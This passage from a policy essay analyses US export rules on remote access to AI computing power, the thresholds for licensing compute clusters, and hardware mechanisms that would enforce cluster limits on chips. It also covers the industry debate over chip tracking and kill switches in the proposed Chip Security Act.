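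An older provision, section 744.23, adds a second test. It requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" based in a restricted country. BIS now says that this includes chips in a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The two tests catch different arrangements:

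| Foreign data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half of the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | none | no | no |
| 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | yes | no |
| 1,000 H100s | 600 H100s | no, about 9.5 million | yes |
| 1,000 H100s | 800 H100s | yes, about 12.7 million | yes |

A "yes" in either of the last two columns means the supplier needs a licence. BIS decides applications under the new section case by case, but Katten notes that the agency still presumes it will refuse most direct sales. A Chinese company may therefore be more likely to get permission to rent a powerful chip than to buy one.

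### Checking the customer's customers

A chip supplier usually knows who is buying its hardware, but not who will rent it. The rule requires the supplier to obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks and be able to show it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether people or companies from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

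If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, BIS treats this as a warning sign and presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping. "Knowledge" in US export law already includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. The presumption gives suppliers a commercial reason to press for answers, since most would rather lose one customer than risk an export violation.

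The checks also extend beyond the company that signs the rental contract. Holland & Knight reports that the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A German software firm could create a licensing problem for its cloud provider by training a model for a client in Shanghai. To discover this, the provider would need to know what its customer does as well as who owns it. The wording about providing models seems particularly broad, because many ordinary software companies sell access to models across borders.

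The duty to obtain a licence stays with the chips after delivery. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one. The duty can fall even on a second-hand buyer who had no part in the original export.

All of this is quicker to introduce than a hardware lock, but it is burdensome. A data centre has to screen every customer to find the few that will come near 12 million TPP, so even small users who are exempt from the licence have to answer questions. How well the screening works will depend on whether data centres can identify who is behind shell companies, and the rule gives them no new power to demand documents.

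### Existing services and recommender systems

Some data centres were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies when the rule appeared. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026, which is by 17 February 2027. Applying by then is not enough. An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", so it may be unable to buy more American chips.

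This provision applies to data centres that provide a "significant" volume of computing power, but the rule does not define "significant" for this purpose. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect that anything above 12 million TPP would count. WilmerHale also points out that BIS has not identified which prohibition the new licences would lift. An operator could therefore be unsure whether it needs a licence and what the licence would permit.

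The rule exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network suggests. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. To qualify, a system must be designed and used only to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, and the supplier must report the arrangement. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify.

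The exemption spares a large and fairly harmless business, but it is hard to police. The same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and their TPP is the same either way. Confirming that a customer qualifies therefore requires monitoring what it runs, which a licence based on quantity was supposed to avoid. Katten also found that the rule contradicts its own preamble. The rule exempts recommender systems, but the preamble says that operators already serving them can continue for 90 days and will then need a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

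### Licences for five countries

The rule has a separate provision for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that buyers will pass chips on to prohibited users. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of the five, whatever the use or size of the order. This part of the rule requires licences by the chip and by the country, so an exporter needs one to send a single H100 server to a Malaysian company, even though the order is far below 12 million TPP.

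Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. These must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to a summary from National Law Review (2026). The reports would give BIS a record of where American companies' chips in these countries are supposed to be, but would not prove that the chips stayed there.

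The exemption does not cover remote access. The five-country provision lets an American cloud company bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but the company still needs one under section 744.24 if the site provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. WilmerHale confirms that the new section makes no exception for data centres run by American companies.

BIS can add other countries to the list. It also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export controls. This is unusually heavy pressure on countries not under an arms embargo, and it suggests that BIS doubts customer checks alone will be enough.

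### Whether existing law covers remote access

Congress gave BIS its power over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law clearly covers shipping a chip to Malaysia. It is less clear whether the law covers a Malaysian company that already owns the chip and rents it to a customer in Beijing, because only data crosses a border.

According to WilmerHale, BIS used to say that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to" the export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would amend the 2018 law to cover access to controlled technology through cloud computing. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when WilmerHale published its analysis in mid-November. If the current Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027,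 supporters will have to introduce it again.

With the new rule, BIS tries to do without the bill by regulating the hardware instead of the service. US export regulations already define a "transfer (in-country)" as a change in the end use or end user of an item within a foreign country. BIS treats the decision to rent a large number of chips to a Chinese company as such a change, so the operator needs permission for a transfer even though the chips don't move. BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of controls on companies that already needed a licence to buy the same chips.

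This argument seems strongest for new shipments. BIS has long restricted exports according to what the buyer will do with them, and requiring a licence from a supplier who knows that a data centre is about to serve a Chinese company follows the same approach. The argument is weaker for an operator abroad who bought its chips legally and later signs a new customer. Jones Day observes that US controls now require licences based on the services that companies provide with the items. WilmerHale finds it unclear whether BIS can legally impose every part of the rule.

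BIS has made its position harder to defend by claiming that some of these arrangements were already illegal. It says section 744.23 "is not, and has never been limited" to companies that receive the chips themselves, and encourages those in breach to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules arguably did not prevent remote access. The claim is also hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice on cloud services, although that advice was general and did not concern chips that an exporter had supplied on a Chinese company's behalf.

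The rule might keep some of its force even if a legal challenge succeeded. Foreign data centres need a steady supply of new American chips, and BIS can restrict future shipments, so operators have a reason to comply even with a duty they think a court would reject. The Remote Access Security Act would give that duty a firmer legal basis, but it would not by itself settle the threshold or the definition of a linked data centre.

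Even with the bill, export law would be a poor basis for licensing clusters in general. According to National Law Review, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. Under the rule, a Chinese company that cannot rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia without a licence could still rent them in Texas. A government that wanted to license the largest clusters wherever they were would need a separate domestic law.

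### What 12 million TPP can do

At the 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation used above, the 758 H100s that exceed the threshold would perform:

758 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second

To reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, they would need:

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup>) ≈ 33.3 million seconds ≈ 386 days

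A Chinese company that stayed just below the threshold with one provider would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it could not realistically train a model of that size there.

It could train a smaller one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. The same work would take about five months on 758 H100s. V3 is old by the standards of late 2026, but it was among the best openly available models when it came out. So the threshold limits how quickly a company can train and how large a model it can attempt, but does not prevent it from training capable models.

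The number format also changes the result considerably. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit calculations. If a developer achieved 40% utilisation at 8 bits, the 386 days would fall to 193. The difference is greater on the newer Rubin GPUs, where the 86 that reach the threshold would need about 193 days at 8 bits but about 840 at 16 bits. One customer could therefore take about four times as long as another at the same legal limit.

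BIS says it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, but a threshold of 12 million TPP is quite generous for running them. A company just below it could run 47 copies of Mistral Large 4 at once, each on two H100 servers, which is enough for a sizeable commercial service.

The limit is still stricter than under the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a customer import more than twice as much TPP each year without a licence. A fixed limit also becomes stricter in practice as chips improve. National Law Review calculates that five of Nvidia's GB200 racks exceed the limit, or four of the later GB300 racks. Customers who rent whole racks will reach the limit with fewer of them, and BIS will receive more applications unless it raises it.

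### Why other thresholds are so different

Executive Order 14110 set a far higher threshold for clusters. Apart from its rule on training runs, it required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster to report its location and total computing power. The duty applied to machines in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. The order did not specify a number format. At the H100's 8-bit peak, the threshold comes to:

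10<sup>20</sup> ÷ (1,979 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 50,500 H100s

At the 16-bit peak it would be about 101,000. The Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from American industry, so the order covered the domestic sites that export rules leave out. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Under the order, a cluster just large enough to be reported (about 50,500 H100s) would take 58 days to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that made a training run reportable, assuming 16-bit calculations at 40% utilisation. Officials would therefore have known about the few clusters able to complete such a run within a couple of months. Because the order required only reporting, a high threshold was enough, and it kept the burden on a small number of rich companies.

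The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, proposes a much lower threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, or two ordinary servers, in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Countries would have to move any larger cluster into a declared facility that international inspectors could monitor. The draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, have sufficiently fast connections or work on a shared task.

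The draft's ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations helps explain MIRI's figure. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach that total, so an owner outside the monitored facilities could not easily break the ban with one cluster. MIRI also expects better algorithms to reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs, which is a reason to set the limit lower than today's training runs would suggest. The draft still leaves out most individuals, since 16 H100s cost several hundred thousand dollars.

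The table compares the three. It includes the electricity H100 servers would use, excluding cooling, and the time a cluster at the threshold would need to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

| Scheme | H100-equivalents | Electricity | Time for 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Duty above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | about 50,500 | 64 megawatts | 6 days | report the cluster |
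| Remote-access rule | 758, counting only companies from restricted countries | 1 megawatt | 386 days | obtain an export licence |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 | 20 kilowatts | 50 years | move the chips to a monitored facility |

The highest threshold is more than 3,000 times the lowest, mainly because the three schemes have different aims. The order was meant to inform the government about the frontier, while the November rule is meant to keep large amounts of computing power from particular customers. MIRI wants to stop anyone from reaching the frontier in secret, so its scheme would have to control clusters far too small to train a frontier model today. None of the three is a straightforward licence for large clusters, so experience with any one of them will be only a rough guide to how such a licence would work.

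The usual arguments for cluster licensing are also much stronger at the top of this range. A 64-megawatt cluster is easy to spot, and only a few companies can afford one. A one-megawatt customer inside a larger data centre can't be seen from outside, which is why the November rule relies so heavily on customer checks. Two servers can sit in an ordinary office building. To enforce a limit of 16 accelerators, inspectors would have to track nearly every data-centre accelerator in the world, because anyone with 16 could exceed the limit by buying one more.

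## Chips that enforce limits on clusters

A government could also require permission only for large clusters or very large training runs, and have the chips enforce the rule. Chips would work freely in small groups. Supporters hope to combine the narrow scope of cluster licensing with the automatic enforcement of an operating licence. A company that lied about its customers, for example, still couldn't assemble a frontier cluster. The drawback is that every accelerator would need the new controls.

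Engineers have proposed restricting which chips can connect (a fixed set), how fast they can exchange data (a bandwidth limit), or what work they do together (a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG). Two hypothetical buyers help to compare these proposals. One buys 64 H100s to serve a finished model to customers. The other buys 64 such lots, or 4,096 H100s, to join into one training cluster. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 71 days, while a single lot would need more than 12 years.

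### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the fixed set in the same January 2024 report that described the licence, meter and throttle. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the manufacturer would build a group of chips into one pod and authorise each chip to connect at high speed only with the others in the pod. Connections to anything outside would be very slow. The chips would also check for altered firmware or added chips, and would stop working if they detected either.

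A fixed set of 64 chips would suit the first buyer. Mistral Large 4 needs two servers of eight H100s each to run at 8 bits, so the buyer could run four copies at once. The second buyer would have 64 separate pods that could each train a small model but could not work as one machine. Even if a government later approved the larger cluster, this buyer would have to replace the hardware, because the manufacturer had fixed the size of each pod.

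An adjustable cap would avoid this problem. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity, check the identity of any chip that tried to connect, and refuse connections beyond a set number. A regulator could raise the cap for an approved customer by sending a signed authorisation. The chips would check the cap periodically and cut connections if the regulator had lowered it. The first buyer would still need no permission, and the second could apply for a cap of 4,096.

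Letting a regulator adjust caps remotely would give attackers another target, because a forged authorisation could raise a cap. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether remote adjustment is possible without creating weaknesses that a moderately well-funded attacker could exploit.

### Bandwidth limits

A chip with a bandwidth limit can connect to any number of others, but too slowly for large-scale training. rebuilding.tech lists both fixed sets and "bandwidth bottlenecking" among the possible features of its certified chips.

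To train one model on many groups of chips, a developer can give each group a copy of the model and different text to learn from. The groups normally combine their gradients after every step so that the copies stay identical. Suppose the second buyer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 million tokens per step. The 4,096 H100s would need about 6 seconds for the calculations. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients come to 200 GB, and in a common method of combining them each lot sends out about twice that amount. The exchange therefore takes:

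400 GB ÷ bandwidth out of each lot

H100 servers typically have about 50 GB a second of network bandwidth per chip, or 3,200 GB a second for a lot of 64, so the exchange would take about an eighth of a second. With a limit of 1 GB a second per lot, the exchange would take 400 seconds. Each step would then last about 406 seconds, compared with 380 seconds for one lot working alone, so the buyer would gain nothing from the other 4,032 chips.

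The same limit would hardly affect the first buyer. Even 100,000 tokens a second, at a generous 10 bytes each, come to 1 megabyte a second, a thousandth of what the limit allows. Loading a new model would be slower, taking about 18 minutes for the weights of Mistral Large 4.

These figures assume that the lots exchange gradients after every step. If the second buyer could train the model well with one exchange every 100 steps, the delay would average 4 seconds per step, and the cluster would run at about 60% of its normal speed. O'Gara and colleagues expect better methods of decentralised training to weaken cluster limits more than operating licences or location checks.

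### How a flexHEG would work

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective control. This is the single-enclosure design that Ansari compared with Petrie's scattered security blocks. The additional processor in the enclosure, called the guarantee processor, would check the accelerator's work against a set of rules and could block anything that broke them.

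In the strongest version, all data and instructions would have to pass through the guarantee processor to reach the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne call this arrangement an interlock in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). The guarantee processor could then treat the accelerator as a black box, without trusting its maker's proprietary design. They think outside developers could most easily build the interlock into the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, because data-centre operators can already swap one maker's card for another's.

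The rules would be software, so governments could change them without replacing the chips. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early description of the idea, made this a basic requirement. A regulator might begin with a limit on cluster size and later add one on training runs. The guarantee processor would accept a new rule only with the signatures of whichever parties had authority over it.

Before a group of chips could work together, their guarantee processors would exchange encryption keys:

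1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor finds its own chip's recipients in this declaration.
3. It asks an outside authority to approve them and receives their public keys.
4. It creates a random key for encrypting its chip's outgoing data.
5. It locks this key with the recipients' public keys and sends it to them.
6. The recipients unlock the key and use it to read the data.

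A chip without the right key could receive the data but not use it. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version in which the guarantee processors look up public keys in a local table, so no authority has to approve the cluster.

The guarantee processors could also count the operations behind a model. Each would keep a list of how many operations every chip had contributed and send the list along with any data. The recipient would add any new chips to its own list and, for chips already on it, keep the higher figure.

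Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a single total, chip A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. With separate entries, the total stays at 3,000. A list covering a million chips would need only about 30 megabytes.

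Suppose the rules required a licence for any cluster above 1,024 chips and any training run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The first buyer would declare 64 chips and start work. The second would declare 4,096, and the guarantee processors would not exchange keys without a licence. If the rules covered only training runs, the second buyer's cluster could start without a licence, but would reach the limit and have to stop after about 71 days. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an authority could issue a licence after an audit of the developer, or for a specific training run, and could make it expire.

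The second buyer might try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips and loading the model as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring an auditor to vouch for large amounts of incoming data, or accepting such data only after a long delay. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a three-month delay, they estimate that reaching 10<sup>27</sup> this way would take at least 30 months.

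### Whether small users would really be free

A flexHEG could still leave small users dependent on a regulator. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor might block the chip unless the owner installed an update about every three months. This requirement would amount to an operating licence for the first buyer's 64 chips.

Their answer is a "baseline ruleset", a permanent list of permitted uses that would survive an expired licence or update. It could allow any work on a cluster below a certain size, as long as its outside connections were too slow for it to join a larger one. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights. The guarantee is only meaningful if the regulator can't withdraw it, but then the regulator can't force owners to fix a loophole in it either. Petrie and Aarne also find it hard to choose the right level, because a generous baseline would leave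 little to regulate and a very strict one would protect hardly anybody.

Size limits are also awkward for companies that serve large models, which also need fast links between chips. Our first buyer can manage with 64 H100s, but a 64-chip limit would rule out a standard Nvidia rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. If a regulator raised the limit to 1,152 chips to allow Google's TPU 8i pods, it would also permit a cluster of 1,152 Rubin GPUs, which equals about 10,200 H100s by the TPP measure and could train a powerful model.

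A limit measured in TPP would account for differences between chips, but not for the overlap between serving and training. As chips and algorithms improve, a regulator may want to lower the limit, for the reason CNAS and MIRI both give, while companies serving larger models ask for a higher one.

Petrie and colleagues propose letting authorities approve specific work as well as small clusters. An authority would sign a particular model, together with its safeguards, and the chips could then run it even in a cluster too large for general use. If authorities signed the most popular models, most chips that serve models might never need an operating licence. But a company that modified a model would presumably need a new signature, which would in effect be a licence. The authority also could not withdraw its approval if the model later proved dangerous.

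### Broken chips and rebuilt clusters

Owners often change their clusters for ordinary reasons. Chips fail, companies move servers between projects, and some sell part of their hardware. If 5% of H100s failed each year, the first buyer would lose about three chips and the second about 200. In a strict fixed set, a replacement chip would look just like an unauthorised addition. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an unsolved problem.

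A manufacturer could include spare chips in each set to replace any that fail. Petrie and Aarne suggest this for sealed enclosures that hold many accelerators, since opening an enclosure for repairs would weaken its security. Using spares would be easier in Nvidia's racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. Spares would not help an owner who wanted to sell half a set or combine two sets.

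Adjustable caps and flexHEGs handle these changes better because software determines which chips belong to the cluster. The owner of a flexHEG cluster would replace the broken chip, submit a new declaration and let the guarantee processors exchange keys again. But if an outside authority had to approve every declaration, a fault in its service could delay a routine repair. The local version would avoid this, but the authority would no longer receive a report of each cluster.

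### How a chip could determine the size of its cluster

No single hardware component can detect the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a server's main processor can detect its own connections but may have no information about the rest of the network, and that network cards and switches detect only the devices directly attached to them. Management software covers the whole cluster, but the owner runs it and could alter it. Data centres also use equipment and software from many suppliers, so one program might not work everywhere.

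Counting only each chip's direct connections would miss large clusters, because in a grid each chip connects to only a few neighbours, yet data can pass from one to the next across thousands of chips. Encryption could prevent chips from communicating until the operator has declared every link. The guarantee processors or the outside authority could then count all the chips that connect, directly or through others. Operators would have an incentive to declare the links accurately, because undeclared chips would not receive encryption keys.

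This protection could fail if an attacker compromised a few chips, which O'Gara and colleagues warn could pass gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. In our example, the second buyer might need to compromise only one chip in each lot, or 64 of the 4,096. If each of those chips could send data at 50 GB a second, exchanging gradients would take 8 seconds and each training step about 14. The cluster would run at a little over 40% of its normal speed, or about 27 times as fast as a single lot. Under an operating licence, by contrast, the buyer would have to unlock every chip.

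Data could also leave an accelerator through the server's main processor instead of the links between accelerators. Engineers could slow that route to discourage this, but the accelerator also uses it for legitimate data. A flexHEG interlock would have to cover every route into and out of the accelerator.

The second buyer could even keep the lots separate and train a different model on each, each specialising in certain questions. Another program would then send each question to the right model. Petrie and colleagues concede that the chips would have no straightforward way to detect that the models were parts of one system. They expect a collection of small specialised models to be less capable than one large model, and suggest setting limits conservatively and asking developers to report what each training run is for.

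### Feasibility, cost and lead time

O'Gara and colleagues based their report on an August 2024 workshop where researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy discussed cluster limits. The participants did not settle which component should enforce the limit, how large a pod should be or how slow its outside connections should be. They found that some of the necessary hardware already exists. The H100 can encrypt data travelling between the accelerator and the rest of the server, but it would probably need extra circuits to encrypt its much faster links to other accelerators.

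Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of that encryption. An H100 can send 900 GB a second over its fast links, and encrypting each byte takes about 75 operations. As a share of the chip's 8-bit capacity, this is:

(900 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 3.4%

Encrypting only the slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits could lower them. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that companies would tolerate a 1–2% increase in cost under normal conditions and 5% to comply with a regulation. Encryption alone might fit within the 5%, but the guarantee processor and enclosure would add to the cost.

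They put the price of a major outside research effort at $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its main parts add up to between about 50 and 90 person-years of work, not counting integration and deployment:

| Part of the system | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows signs of tampering | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Reliable record of the accelerator's operations | about 24 |
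| Automatic checks against the rules | 14 or more |

The research budget is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier data centre, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Cooperation from chip makers and data-centre operators matters more, because an outside team would need their help to install what it develops. They may have their own reason to help, since the same encryption protects valuable model weights from theft.

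Petrie and colleagues are confident some version of a flexHEG is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. An existing prototype measures an accelerator's power consumption, which is far simpler than controlling all its data with an interlock. Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably break into the best enclosures available today.

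The designers have also given up, at least for now, on the original vision of chips that would enforce the rules on their own, without anyone needing to know where the chips were. A chip cannot detect whether a user intends to repair a security flaw or exploit it, and few people would trust an untested device to enforce the rules alone. Petrie and colleagues therefore expect early versions to need occasional inspections and a register of owners and locations. This makes flexHEGs more an addition to cluster licensing than a replacement for it.

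Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. They estimated two to four years if engineers could add the system easily through firmware or replacement parts. If manufacturers had to build it into new accelerators, they expected 3.7 to 7.9 years before chips without it were no longer useful for frontier development. This includes one to four years to change the designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for newer chips to displace the old ones, and the total would be longer if growth in computing power slowed. If work began in December 2026, the easier route would allow deployment between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030, while chips with the system built in would displace older ones between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

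## The case against mandatory licensing

Nvidia and several American trade associations oppose laws that would require new controls inside chips. Some of their arguments concern a power to disable a chip, while others concern a duty to show where it is. People on both sides often merge the two. This makes the case against tracking look stronger than it is, because the dangers of disabling chips get attributed to tracking as well. It also makes the case against disabling look weaker than it is, because tracking is much easier to build than a way to disable chips.

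Most of the dispute in Congress has been about the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chip makers would have to track their advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspected that any had reached prohibited users, but a chip in the wrong country would keep working. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. But a later study would consider whether to slow chips down, and a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said the bill left remote kill switches possible. Both descriptions are fair, since Congress could require tracking now and add kill switches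 later.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that regulators should write rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He now plans a bill for 2027 that would require an operating licence for advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect.

| Control | If a chip reaches a prohibited buyer | Can an outsider stop a working chip? |
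|---|---|---|
| Location verification | officials may find out | no |
| Expiring operating licence | the chip stops when its licence runs out | yes, by refusing to renew |
| Remote off switch | the chip stops on command, if the signal arrives | yes, at once |

### Whether a lock would help attackers

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., raised the security objection in August 2025, arguing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that building backdoors and kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers and ...". Engineers normally protect a system with several layers of defence, so that no single failure can shut it down. A kill switch undermines that protection, because anyone who gains control of it could stop every chip that has one. A company can fix faulty software, but a flaw in the circuitry stays until the owner replaces the chip. Nvidia adds that its processors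 work in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems, where a shutdown could be dangerous.

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government would have kept copies of the keys so that officials could read encrypted messages. Nvidia says that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that the back door undermined users' confidence.

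Supporters of chip licensing can answer several of these points. Current proposals exclude many of the machines on Nvidia's list. CSIS says the draft Chip Security Act excludes consumer hardware and "edge devices" (computers that run outside data centres). The CNAS proposal for operating licences covers only data-centre chips.

An expiring licence is also harder to turn against the owner than a remote switch. The chip stops when its licences run out, so a hacker has no shutdown order to forge. Someone who stole the regulator's key could issue false licences, which would defeat the control but would not shut down any chips. To do that, an attacker would have to block renewals until the stored licences ran out, which would take about 27 days if a company held four of Petrie's 6.8-day licences for each chip. Someone who stole the manufacturer's firmware key could do more damage, but that danger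 already exists because today's chips depend on signed firmware.

The Clipper Chip is an awkward precedent for both sides. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while evading government access. A similar flaw in a chip lock would let owners escape the licence, which would suggest that the lock might not work, but not that it would endanger hospitals.

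Nvidia's objection is most persuasive against the locks that are hardest to bypass. Petrie's design, which scatters security blocks across the chip, would need fresh licences after every power cut, so an attack on the licensing servers during a blackout could keep a whole data centre offline.

Location verification does not create this danger, because answering a location check gives nobody control of the chip. Nvidia's lobbyists nevertheless warned congressional staff that tracking would create security vulnerabilities, according to a Semafor report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). The warning has some basis, since any additional software can contain bugs, but it is a much weaker objection than the one to kill switches. Nvidia has since decided to make some of its customers install tracking software.

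### Foreign buyers and the H20 dispute

At the end of July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it had designed for Chinese customers to comply with US export limits. The agency said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports that the agency demanded documents about the alleged back door. Nvidia denied that any such feature existed, and Reber published his post the following week.

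Opponents fear that a mandate would give every foreign buyer a similar reason for suspicion. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that industry executives say the proposed measures would discourage export deals, particularly if chip tracking became law, and that trade groups expect Chinese competitors to gain the lost sales. The measures could also hurt Nvidia's competitor AMD, as well as Microsoft and OpenAI, which are trying to build data centres abroad. Dataquest's opinion article *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* similarly warns that the bill would raise questions about the reliability of American AI technology.

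The H20 dispute is only partial evidence for this. China made its accusation when no American law required tracking or a lock. Proposals alone may have been enough to cause trouble, so rejecting the bill would not necessarily restore trust. China is also a poor guide to future losses, because Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was already near zero by August 2026, according to The Standard.

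The argument therefore depends on buyers elsewhere, and an operating licence would be a serious disadvantage for them. A bank in Brazil would need a foreign regulator's approval every few weeks to keep its own chips running. Better protection against hackers would not help, because the bank would be worried about the regulator itself. Tracking is a much smaller burden, because a company that already has to tell its supplier where the chips will go gives up little more by confirming that they are still there.

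Supporters reply that existing export controls also drive customers away. rebuilding.tech argues that broad export bans push demand towards foreign chips and encourage manufacturers to design American parts out of their products. If a locked chip replaced a ban, the buyer would choose between that chip and no American chip. Opponents would have the stronger argument if the lock were added to existing controls or applied to countries that can now buy freely.

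The industry is also divided over tracking. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter from companies that back the bill. One of them, GeoComply, called better location verification a straightforward win for American security and industry, though it sells location checks and would presumably benefit from a mandate.

### Whether the technology is ready

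The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act in a statement on 3 March 2026, saying it could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". It added that rushing to require costly and unproven features could undermine global trust in American chips.

How fair this is depends on the mechanism. The bill would accept inspections of the building, company attestations or signals from the chip itself. The simplest signal-based check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so:

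maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A slow network can also delay the answer, so a late answer does not prove that anyone has moved the chip.

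A smuggler could fake a chip's location by putting another machine near the server to answer for the chip. rebuilding.tech says this might require extracting a private key from every GPU and forging thousands of precisely timed replies, which perhaps only a state-backed attacker could manage. Taking the chips offline would be easier, but they would then stop proving they were in the right place, and officials would know which ones to look for.

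The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says prototypes of location verification already work on H100s. It also quotes Nvidia as calling a software-based version "technically feasible to develop". Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology to track chips was readily available. Trade associations answer that small demonstrations prove little, and want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. A staged introduction that starts with one generation of chips or one region could satisfy both sides.

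Foster's account makes the industry's position harder to defend. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had privately said they could implement the tracking measures, and that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview and reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his description. The account rests on the recollection of Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, who also said the representatives never put anything in writing.

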